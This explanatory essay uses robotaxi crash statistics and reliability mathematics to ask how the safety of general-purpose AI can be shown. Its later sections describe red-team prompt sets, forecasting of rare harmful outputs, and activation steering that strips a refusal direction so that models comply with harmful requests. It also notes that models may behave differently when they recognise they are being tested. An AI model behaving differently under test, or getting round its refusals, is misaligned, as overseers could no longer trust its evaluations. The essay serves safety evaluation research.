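# What the validation of driverless cars can teach about showing that other AI systems are safe

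## What did it take to show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, within stated conditions, without a human ready to take over. Its best-known use is the robotaxi, a driverless car that passengers hail by app. Since the mid-2010s, engineers, statisticians and regulators have had to work out how to show that such a system drives safely enough to use. Developers of general-purpose AI, meaning models and agents that people use for many tasks the developer never specified, now face a similar question, and some researchers have looked to driverless cars for help.

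Driver assistance systems differ from driverless cars because a person still watches the road and is responsible for what the car does. Some, such as lane keeping and automatic emergency braking, help with steering or braking. Partially automated systems handle steering and speed together for long stretches, but the driver must still supervise them. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that partial automation is a convenience feature that adds nothing to safety. He credited the documented safety gains to other features of the car, and warned that vehicles that monitor their drivers poorly are prone to injure and kill people. Whether a driver remains responsible also changes what researchers need to measure. As Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the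 Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, researchers judged airbags by frontal crashes because those are the crashes in which airbags work. An automated driving system does all of the driving, so its crash rate has to include every type of crash.

A few terms recur in this subject. Exposure is the amount of use over which analysts count harm, such as miles driven. The harm rate is the number of harmful events of a stated kind divided by exposure. The baseline is whatever analysts compare the system with, usually human drivers on the same streets. The operational design domain is the conditions in which a developer designs a system to work and claims it is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Koopman (2024) says the argument should also be compelling, comprehensible and sound.

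### From test miles to large fleets

In the early years, the public evidence consisted mostly of test miles and disengagements, which are moments when the automation stops driving and the human test driver takes over. California required companies testing on its roads to report disengagements every year. The number of disengagements was a poor guide to safety because only a tiny fraction of them are related to a hazard, and in those cases the test driver often prevents the collision an analyst would want to count.

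Test mileage had a different weakness, which was that deaths are rare. Scanlon and colleagues put US road deaths in 2024 at 39,345 over 3.3 trillion miles, or 1.20 per 100 million miles. We should therefore expect no deaths from a test fleet that covers a few million miles, whether it drives somewhat better or somewhat worse than people. The RAND Corporation worked through this problem in its 2016 paper *Driving to Safety*, and after that it was hard to maintain that test driving alone could show, before release, whether driverless cars were safer than human drivers.

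Developers combined several kinds of evidence. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, describes more than 6.1 million automated miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. When the operator disengaged the system, Waymo simulated what would probably have happened otherwise. Gardner Business Media's *Waymo Reports Autonomous Safety Record* gives the total as 47 collisions and near misses, 18 on the road and 29 only in simulation. Developers used the safety case to organize evidence from simulation, track tests and hazard analysis, and it now has its own standard, UL 4600, which Koopman originated.

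Those Phoenix data contained just 65,000 rider-only miles (with no human driver in the vehicle) up to September 2020. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) had 7.1 million, and the version they published the next year put the rate of injury crashes 80% below the human rate, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo had passed 96 million rider-only miles by June 2025. It now drives more than 4 million miles a week, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026.

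### How Waymo arrives at its figures

Waymo publishes its comparison with human drivers on its Safety Impact Data Hub. The September 24, 2026 release, still the newest in late November, covers 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

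The calculation needs four numbers, the crashes and miles driven for Waymo's cars and for human drivers, and most of the work is in making the two sides comparable. Waymo's crashes come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires of every operator. NHTSA's order does not require mileage, so Waymo supplies its own. The human crashes come from state police records, and the human miles from state traffic estimates, for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same counties. Waymo then weights the human crash rate by the neighbourhoods where its cars drive. This adjustment can be large. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of San Francisco in which the move to commercial service took the fleet into denser areas and raised the appropriate human baseline to more than 30% above the county average.

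If Waymo drives *m* miles in an area where human-driven vehicles crash at rate *b* per mile, the expected number of crashes *E* is the sum of *m* × *b* over all areas. If *O* crashes are observed, the reduction is 1 − *O*/*E*. The unit is the crashed vehicle rather than the crash. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. The second rate is the fair one to compare with a single robotaxi's.

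Waymo reports rates, percentages and the number of crashes avoided. We derived the underlying crash counts from these by division and calculated confidence intervals from exact Poisson limits on those counts, treating the human rate as known.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
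| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, but the intervals do not cover errors in the baseline. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo scales up the human injury count. Without that correction, the 82% reduction becomes roughly 74%, which is outside the interval but still large. The serious-injury figure has no such correction, so it probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. Its weakness is that it rests on only three Waymo cases. Waymo marks a case as "unknown" when it cannot obtain the police report in time, and two more serious-injury cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

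The pooled percentages also hide differences between cities. Waymo's injury rate varies modestly, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human baseline runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles mainly because the human rates differ so much. More than half of the serious crashes expected of human drivers would be in San Francisco. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so zero is not surprising.

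Nearly half of the 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, for which the reduction is 48%, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed the federal reports on the 45 Waymo crashes between February and August 2025 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 24 of them the Waymo was stationary, and in another 7 it was moving when a vehicle hit it from behind. Three involved passengers opening a door into a bicycle or scooter, and in one a front wheel came off. Understanding AI found only a handful in which Waymo's software was even arguably at fault. However, Waymo wrote the crash descriptions in those reports, which limits how independent such a review can be.

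### What the record leaves open

Waymo analyses its own data. It publishes enough for others to repeat the calculations, and journals have reviewed the method, but the company chooses what to count, and critics quoted by Quartz (2026) want more independent evaluation. IIHS, an outside research institute funded by US car insurers, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It too could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available.

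The finding therefore covers one operator in five metropolitan areas, out of more than ten cities that Waymo serves. Those areas get almost no snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. It also can't adjust for time of day, because the traffic estimates are annual. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's California miles are now driven without a passenger, and a crash in an empty car can't injure a passenger. Waymo answers most of this concern well by pointing out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

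It is too early to tell whether driverless cars reduce deaths, because deaths are so rare. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths would be barely distinguishable from luck. Waymo counts deaths in its serious-injury category and says it has not yet driven enough miles to test them separately.

### Evidence before release and the record after it

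None of these figures existed when Waymo first ran cars without a human driver. An average Phoenix driver would have had about a one in eight chance of an injury crash over the 65,000 rider-only miles of 2019 and 2020, so a record with no injury crashes would have shown almost nothing about whether the cars were safer. Waymo calls the hub "retrospective validation" and says it decides earlier, from its safety case, whether a system is safe enough.

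For that earlier evidence, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and tested its software in simulations of them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also compares how its system reacts to a possible collision with how a hypothetical driver who is sober and watching the hazard would react, which is a stricter standard than the average motorist.

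Outsiders can also test driverless systems before release. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a physical test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. Testing quickly exposes a gap that wide, but it would be much harder to tell a system slightly worse than human drivers from one slightly better.

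The road record is also backward-looking in a second sense, because the software keeps changing. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, argue that fine-tuning a neural network changes its behaviour and makes earlier validation obsolete. Waymo pools all its releases to get enough miles for the statistics. It argues that a good record supports its process for approving releases, and that the same process should then give similar results elsewhere. This is reasonable up to a point. But according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, Waymo stopped all highway trips in November 2026 after eleven incidents in closed lanes within six weeks. None caused a collision, but an excellent record on city streets had not shown that the cars could handle freeway closures.

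### Lessons for other AI, and their premises

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who became senior safety adviser at NHTSA in late 2021, drew the comparison with language models directly in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Both kinds of system, she argues, guess the next item from statistical patterns, whether that item is a word or a steering input. She takes five lessons from the cars:

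- Automation moves human error from the driver's seat to the code, where it lies hidden for longer.
- Failures are hard to foresee. Cars brake hard for no visible reason, and a language model's answer can change with the order of the words in a prompt.
- A probability estimate is no substitute for judgement. A robotaxi from the company Cruise stopped halfway through a left turn because it had wrongly predicted where an oncoming car would go.
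- Models need upkeep as the world changes. Another Cruise car hit an articulated bus after predicting the position of its rear from the dimensions of an ordinary one.
- Failures spread through the surrounding system, as when 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and blocked traffic.

From this she concludes that regulators should set operating boundaries and issue permits rather than impose a ban. Her cases, from 2023 and earlier, show how such systems fail but give little evidence of how often. She wrote that self-driving cars suffered rear-end collisions at about twice the human rate, whereas Waymo now reports about half the expected number of front-to-rear crashes with injuries. The two figures cover different fleets and crash severities, so neither disproves the other. But a system can have all the failure modes she lists and still crash less than people do. She also wrote that a language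 model may produce nonsense while a car can kill, but this contrast weakens once a model acts through tools instead of only answering questions.

Koopman's recent work has a narrower scope, using robotaxis as the worked example for "embodied AI", machine learning that acts on the physical world, such as household robots and medical devices. According to James (2026), he told a conference in June that everyone is struggling with how to evaluate these systems. The Scientific American opinion article *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* goes further, arguing that manipulating words and driving on public roads are fundamentally different.

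Dividing incidents by the amount of use is one practice that can easily be carried over from driverless cars to other AI systems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides reports of automated-driving incidents from a public database of AI failures by miles driven in California. The raw count drifts slightly upwards over the years, while the rate per mile drifts downwards. Neither trend is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the incidents include some from outside California, but the comparison illustrates why a count of AI incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how much the systems were used.

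Dividing by exposure is the first step, and the rest of the method depends on five assumptions. None of them holds perfectly for driving, but they all hold well enough for the Waymo comparison to work.

1. *The system has a defined task.* A mile of driving is much the same kind of activity for a robotaxi and a person, so a single rate can describe performance as a whole.

2. *Harm is countable.* Crashes leave damage, sensors record them and the law requires reports. Even here the definitions can give way: Waymo (2025) stopped comparing minor property damage after a federal rule change, because operators now had to report some kinds of small collision and not others, and no human data followed the same pattern.

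3. *Conditions are stable.* A past rate predicts the next million miles only while the streets, the software and the way people use the service stay roughly as they were.

4. *Failures are independent.* The Poisson intervals assume that one crash does not make another more likely. Cars that share software can break this assumption, and two recalls that Waymo filed on a single day in November 2026 each appear to have covered its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

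5. *The baseline is meaningful.* People already drove the same streets in large numbers, and the police and the states had kept records of their crashes and their miles for decades before the first robotaxi arrived.

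## How much trouble-free use would show that an AI system is safe?

A system that has run for a long time without harming anyone may be safe or just lucky. The less often an unsafe system would fail, the longer the record must be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that failures are independent. The chance of getting through one use without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* at which the run would have happened less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is the solution to

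(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3%, and after 1,000, about 0.3%.

Driving does not divide naturally into trials, so the Poisson form is easier to use. If failures happen at a rate of *λ* per mile, the chance of none in *m* miles is e^(−*λm*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *λ* ≈ 3/*m*, the same rule with miles in place of trials.

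The result is an upper bound, the worst failure rate that still fits the record reasonably well. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The 95% describes the method rather than the system. Someone who uses the rule many times will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. The 3 applies only to a record with no failures. It rises to 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two, so a tester who planned for the minimum exposure and then sees one failure needs nearly 60% more to support the same claim.

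### Applying the rule to road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND paper by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. It uses the equation *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, where *C* is the level of confidence, *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, and *n* is the number of miles. With *C* at 95%, this is the equation above in different letters. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same calculation for injuries requires only 3.9 million miles.

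The 275 million miles is a minimum, and many fleets safer than human drivers would fail the test of driving that far without a death. A fleet that caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would still cause an average of 2.4 over that distance. It would have a 9% chance of passing, compared with 5% for a fleet as deadly as human drivers. Even a fleet that caused 80% fewer deaths would fail nearly half the time.

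A more practical test allows for some deaths and asks whether there are clearly fewer than human drivers would have caused. If *H* is the human death rate and *A* is the improvement as a fraction, Kalra and Paddock's formula can be rearranged as

*n* = (1 − *A*)/*A*² × (1.645 + 0.842)²/*H*.

The two numbers in the middle set the confidence at 95% and the power at 80%. Power is the chance that the test detects an improvement that is real. Because the formula divides by *A*², an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many miles to detect. The expected gap between the two death counts grows in proportion to the distance driven, but the random variation in the counts grows with the square root of that distance, so it takes a great many miles to distinguish a small improvement from chance.

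| What the driving has to show about deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no deaths at all | 275 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, at 50% power | 5 billion |
| The fleet's own death rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion |
| 20% better than human drivers, at 80% power | 11 billion |
| 5% better than human drivers, at 80% power | 215 billion |

Kalra and Paddock point out that these figures are still optimistic because they treat the human death rate as a known constant. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so if it takes decades to show that a fleet is safe, the rate it is compared with will change in the meantime.

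Waymo's 271.3 million miles do not prove a lower death rate than that of human drivers, although they are close to the 275 million in the first row. That row applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries. A single death would put the upper bound on Waymo's death rate at 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. With no deaths, the bound would be 1.10, which is about the human rate in 2013 and slightly below the 1.20 of 2024. Those national rates cover every type of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. Leaving out motorcycles lowers the human rate, so a driverless fleet would have to cover more than 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher.

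Injuries are common enough for the method to work. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it takes 161 million miles of driving to detect a 20% reduction in reported injuries. Waymo has driven further than that and reports a much larger reduction.

One objection to this approach is that it treats mileage as the only evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher argues that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Suppose that engineers are 90% sure their fleet has a tenth of the death rate of human drivers, and that the only other possibility is that the two rates are equal. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 96% sure. Engineers who started at 50% would reach only 73%. Prior evidence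 can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed, but the conclusion then depends heavily on how good that evidence was. The researcher accepts this, and adds that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced the same difficulty long before developers of driverless cars did. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that this requirement still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours of testing without a failure.

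Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center work through a stricter example in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993. If a flight computer is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure must be about ten billion hours. Observing a single failure would take, on average, more than 1.1 million years when testing one computer, or 114 years when testing 10,000.

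Engineers usually fix each fault as it appears in testing, and they can use the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Assuming that this trend would continue perfectly, they calculated that the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aircraft requirement, and that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

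Testing has diminishing returns because frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test records from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time increased nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule this out except to run the software for a long time again. This is a serious problem for language models, because developers retrain them far more freely than aircraft software is changed.

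Littlewood and Strigini also considered combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice and the structure of the system. This raised the level of reliability that engineers could demonstrate, but not nearly enough. A system may well meet the requirement without anyone being able to show it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

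Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing to show that it meets their example requirement, while a system that handles one input a day needs only 1.3 years. The exception doesn't apply to a flight computer, but it partly applies to a chatbot, because a developer can run thousands of test conversations at once. Butler and Finelli also warn that someone has to decide whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

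### From miles to conversations

To show that a model causes harm in no more than one conversation in a million, a developer needs about three million clean test conversations, which is a large but possible test. That bound still allows 1,000 harmful conversations per billion, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries every day. That rate might be acceptable for rude answers, but not for usable instructions for a weapon. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion clean conversations.

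The three million conversations also have to be correctly graded, representative and independent. If the grader notices only half of the harmful conversations, the developer needs six million clean ones to support the same claim. If the grader also raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 conversations, a test of three million will produce 3,000 false alarms for people to review, and a reviewer who has dismissed the first 2,000 may easily dismiss a real one.

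A representative test draws its conversations from the same mixture that the model will receive after release. A test with no conversations in Welsh, for example, cannot show that the harm rate in Welsh is low. The model must also behave in the test as it would in real use, which is doubtful if it can recognise that it is being tested. The results are not independent when many prompts are variations on a few templates, because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others.

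### What a clean test result can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to the prompt collections that developers use for safety tests. The paper is a single-author preprint from July, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. The underlying bound dates from 1983, and Kaur adds a way to calculate, before running a test, what a developer could justifiably claim from a clean result.

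The rule of three again covers the simplest case. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has a 5% chance of giving none in 299 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests, is therefore large enough to expose a 1% harm rate. But a model with a 0.1% harm rate has a 59% chance of passing all 520.

Kaur then asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose that the harm rate is either *p*, which would be too high, or a fraction *r* of that, which would be acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result at the high rate divided by its chance at the low rate:

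*Λ* = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the odds that the model has the higher rate by *Λ* gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 means that the test provided no evidence. For 520 clean prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so even a perfect score provides very little evidence. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 44%.

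To bring the ratio down to some target *τ*, the test needs

*n* ≥ ln *τ* / ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)] ≈ −ln *τ* / [*p*(1 − *r*)].

The table gives Kaur's results for clean tests. All but the first row assume that the acceptable rate is half the high one.

| What a clean result achieves | High rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with the high rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
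| Halves the odds of the high rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on what is at stake. A regulator who starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, should insist on the last row. The largest of the eight test collections that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every row at 1% but not for any row at 0.01%.

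As with cars, comparing two systems takes much more testing than showing that one system's failure rate is below a limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has cut the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs to test each model on about 3,679 prompts, twelve times the 299 in the first row.

Kaur claims that, at a 1% harm rate, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. This is correct but easy to misread. Over 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful answers and a model with a 0.5% rate about three, so a run with only one also points towards the lower rate, though less strongly than a clean run does. At much lower harm rates, a single harmful answer counts against the model and is stronger evidence than a clean run.

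All of these sample sizes assume independent trials. Kaur suggests a standard correction for similar prompts, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family of similar ones and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so three million conversations provide about as much information as 880,000 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but a clean result is always weaker evidence when the trials are clustered than when they are independent.

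Published results often omit the information readers need to make this correction. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that it sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and that four of the prompts drew a harmful response. The share of prompts that draw a harmful response therefore probably lies between 0.3% and 3.1%. But readers can't calculate the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to users, because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

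Kaur also checked whether test prompts resemble ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and a similar collection called HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is expected, because the designers wrote the prompts to imitate attackers. But without further assumptions, a clean result on such prompts cannot show how often a system would cause harm in everyday use. There is also no large public collection of real attacks to check the prompts against.

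### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A test that marks each answer simply as harmful or harmless throws away information. If a model refuses one dangerous request every time and another 999 times in 1,000, a single attempt at each will almost always give the same result. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use this lost information to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. For each query they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in the test to the most dangerous ones that the model is likely to meet after release:

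1. Draw a few hundred queries from the kind of use in question and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high. Fit a straight line through the ten points.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in *N*, where *N* is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score at that point back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst query out of *N*.

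The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which should put the points in step 3 roughly on a line.

On such a line, −ln *p* is multiplied by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. The factor is then two-thirds, which gives a forecast of 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. A developer could therefore foresee a serious problem even if no query in the test had worked more than 1% of the time.

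To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, from before safety training. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could compute directly from a model's internal probabilities.

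The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some of the misses must have been far larger. A simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250). It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

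The forecasts did better in two other experiments. In one, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword that signalled useful instructions. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In the other, they varied the standing instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude. However, a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it would do in a real task.

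Several assumptions might not hold outside these experiments. The forecast uses only ten points, so a different sample of queries can shift it considerably. It also assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the data. Jones and colleagues never forecast across more than three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require six. Finally, they drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries once they learn what works.

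### Sampling from a model made unsafe on purpose

Extreme-value forecasts require the elicitation probability of each query, and small probabilities take many samples to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first used the slow method, sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five small open-weight models, which anyone can download. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. For Microsoft's Phi-4 the figures were 1.0% and 27%.

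An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and at this scale even a very low error rate can distort the result. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests as having produced harm, even if every answer were harmless. The judge's error rate on Phi-4 must have been lower, since it flagged only 27% of the requests, but some of the rarest "harmful" answers may be false alarms.

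The faster method is importance sampling, which statisticians have long used for rare events. The researchers sample from an altered version of the model that often produces harmful answers, rather than waiting for the original to produce one, and then correct for the alteration. To make the altered version, they record the model's internal activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The average difference between the two sets is a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction while the model runs, which is called activation steering, makes the model more likely to comply.

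For each answer *x* from the steered model, the researchers calculate the probability that the original model would write exactly that text, *P*(*x*), and the probability that the steered model would, *Q*(*x*). They give every harmful answer a weight of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) and every harmless one a weight of zero. The average weight over all answers is the estimated harm rate of the original model.

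Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the steered model does so half the time. A harmful answer from the steered model then has an average weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 samples from the steered model will be harmful, so the estimated rate is 250 × 1/5,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

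The method depends on how strongly the researchers steer the model. Harmful answers stay rare if they steer too little, but too much steering makes the model write text that the original would hardly ever produce, and a few answers with unusually large weights can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues use a search procedure to find a good setting from a tenth of the requests. They can also blend the steered model with the original, or switch to the original after the first part of an answer.

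With 1,000 steered samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The comparison leaves out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harm, and 10,000 samples can't confirm a rate much below one in 10,000. The paper also lists far smaller estimates, including one of five in a trillion, but these haven't been checked against ordinary sampling.

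A more basic risk is that some kind of harmful answer that the original model occasionally gives may be rare in the steered model. Blending in the original keeps such answers possible, but a sample of 1,000 could still miss them, and the estimate would then be too low with no sign of a problem. The method also needs access to a model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering, not on agents that act over many steps.

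Checking the method took more than three million ordinary answers per model, as the rule of three requires for a bound of one in a million. But the answers came from only 313 requests, so they provide detailed information about those requests and very little about others. Small changes in wording mattered a great deal. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make the requests more effective as attacks. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst paraphrase.

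Estimates for many wordings can still be useful when combined. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to predict how likely the rest were to include at least one query above a given level of risk, and the predictions were close. However, the same model wrote both groups of paraphrases from the same 309 requests, so the groups resembled each other much more closely than a developer can expect its test prompts to resemble real users' requests.

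## Can a system with no fixed task have a crash rate?

The rule of three is useful only with counts of failures and uses, and both are hard to get for general-purpose AI. A crash rate requires a task, an event that people can recognise and count, a unit of exposure, and someone to record the events and the exposure.

Driverless cars do well on the first three. A robotaxi has one task, a crash is easy to recognise, and the usual unit of exposure is the mile. Scanlon and colleagues catalogued nearly 20 studies that compared automated driving systems with a baseline, and all of them used miles. They also cite two tests that insurers apply to a unit of exposure. It should rise in proportion to the expected loss, and it should be objective and cheap to obtain and check. Miles pass the second test easily and roughly pass the first once analysts adjust for riskier areas, as Waymo does. Even for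 cars, the weak point is who records the miles.

### A federal crash record without mileage

The only national record of driverless crashes in the United States comes from NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021. The order requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) counts 106 manufacturers, developers and operators named in the order and sets out the deadlines. A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a car struck a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Other crashes that damage property go into a monthly report, unless another vehicle hit the driverless car and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000.

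NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require mileage or fleet size. Its purpose is to find defects, and a single report can reveal a defect without mileage data. But the counts are easy to misuse. NHTSA expects about 2,800 five-day reports a year for automated driving systems and about 3,700 for partial automation, which is already on millions of privately owned cars. The totals are fairly close, but partial automation is far more widespread, so they don't show which technology is safer per mile. NHTSA also warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that learns of them only from owners' complaints.

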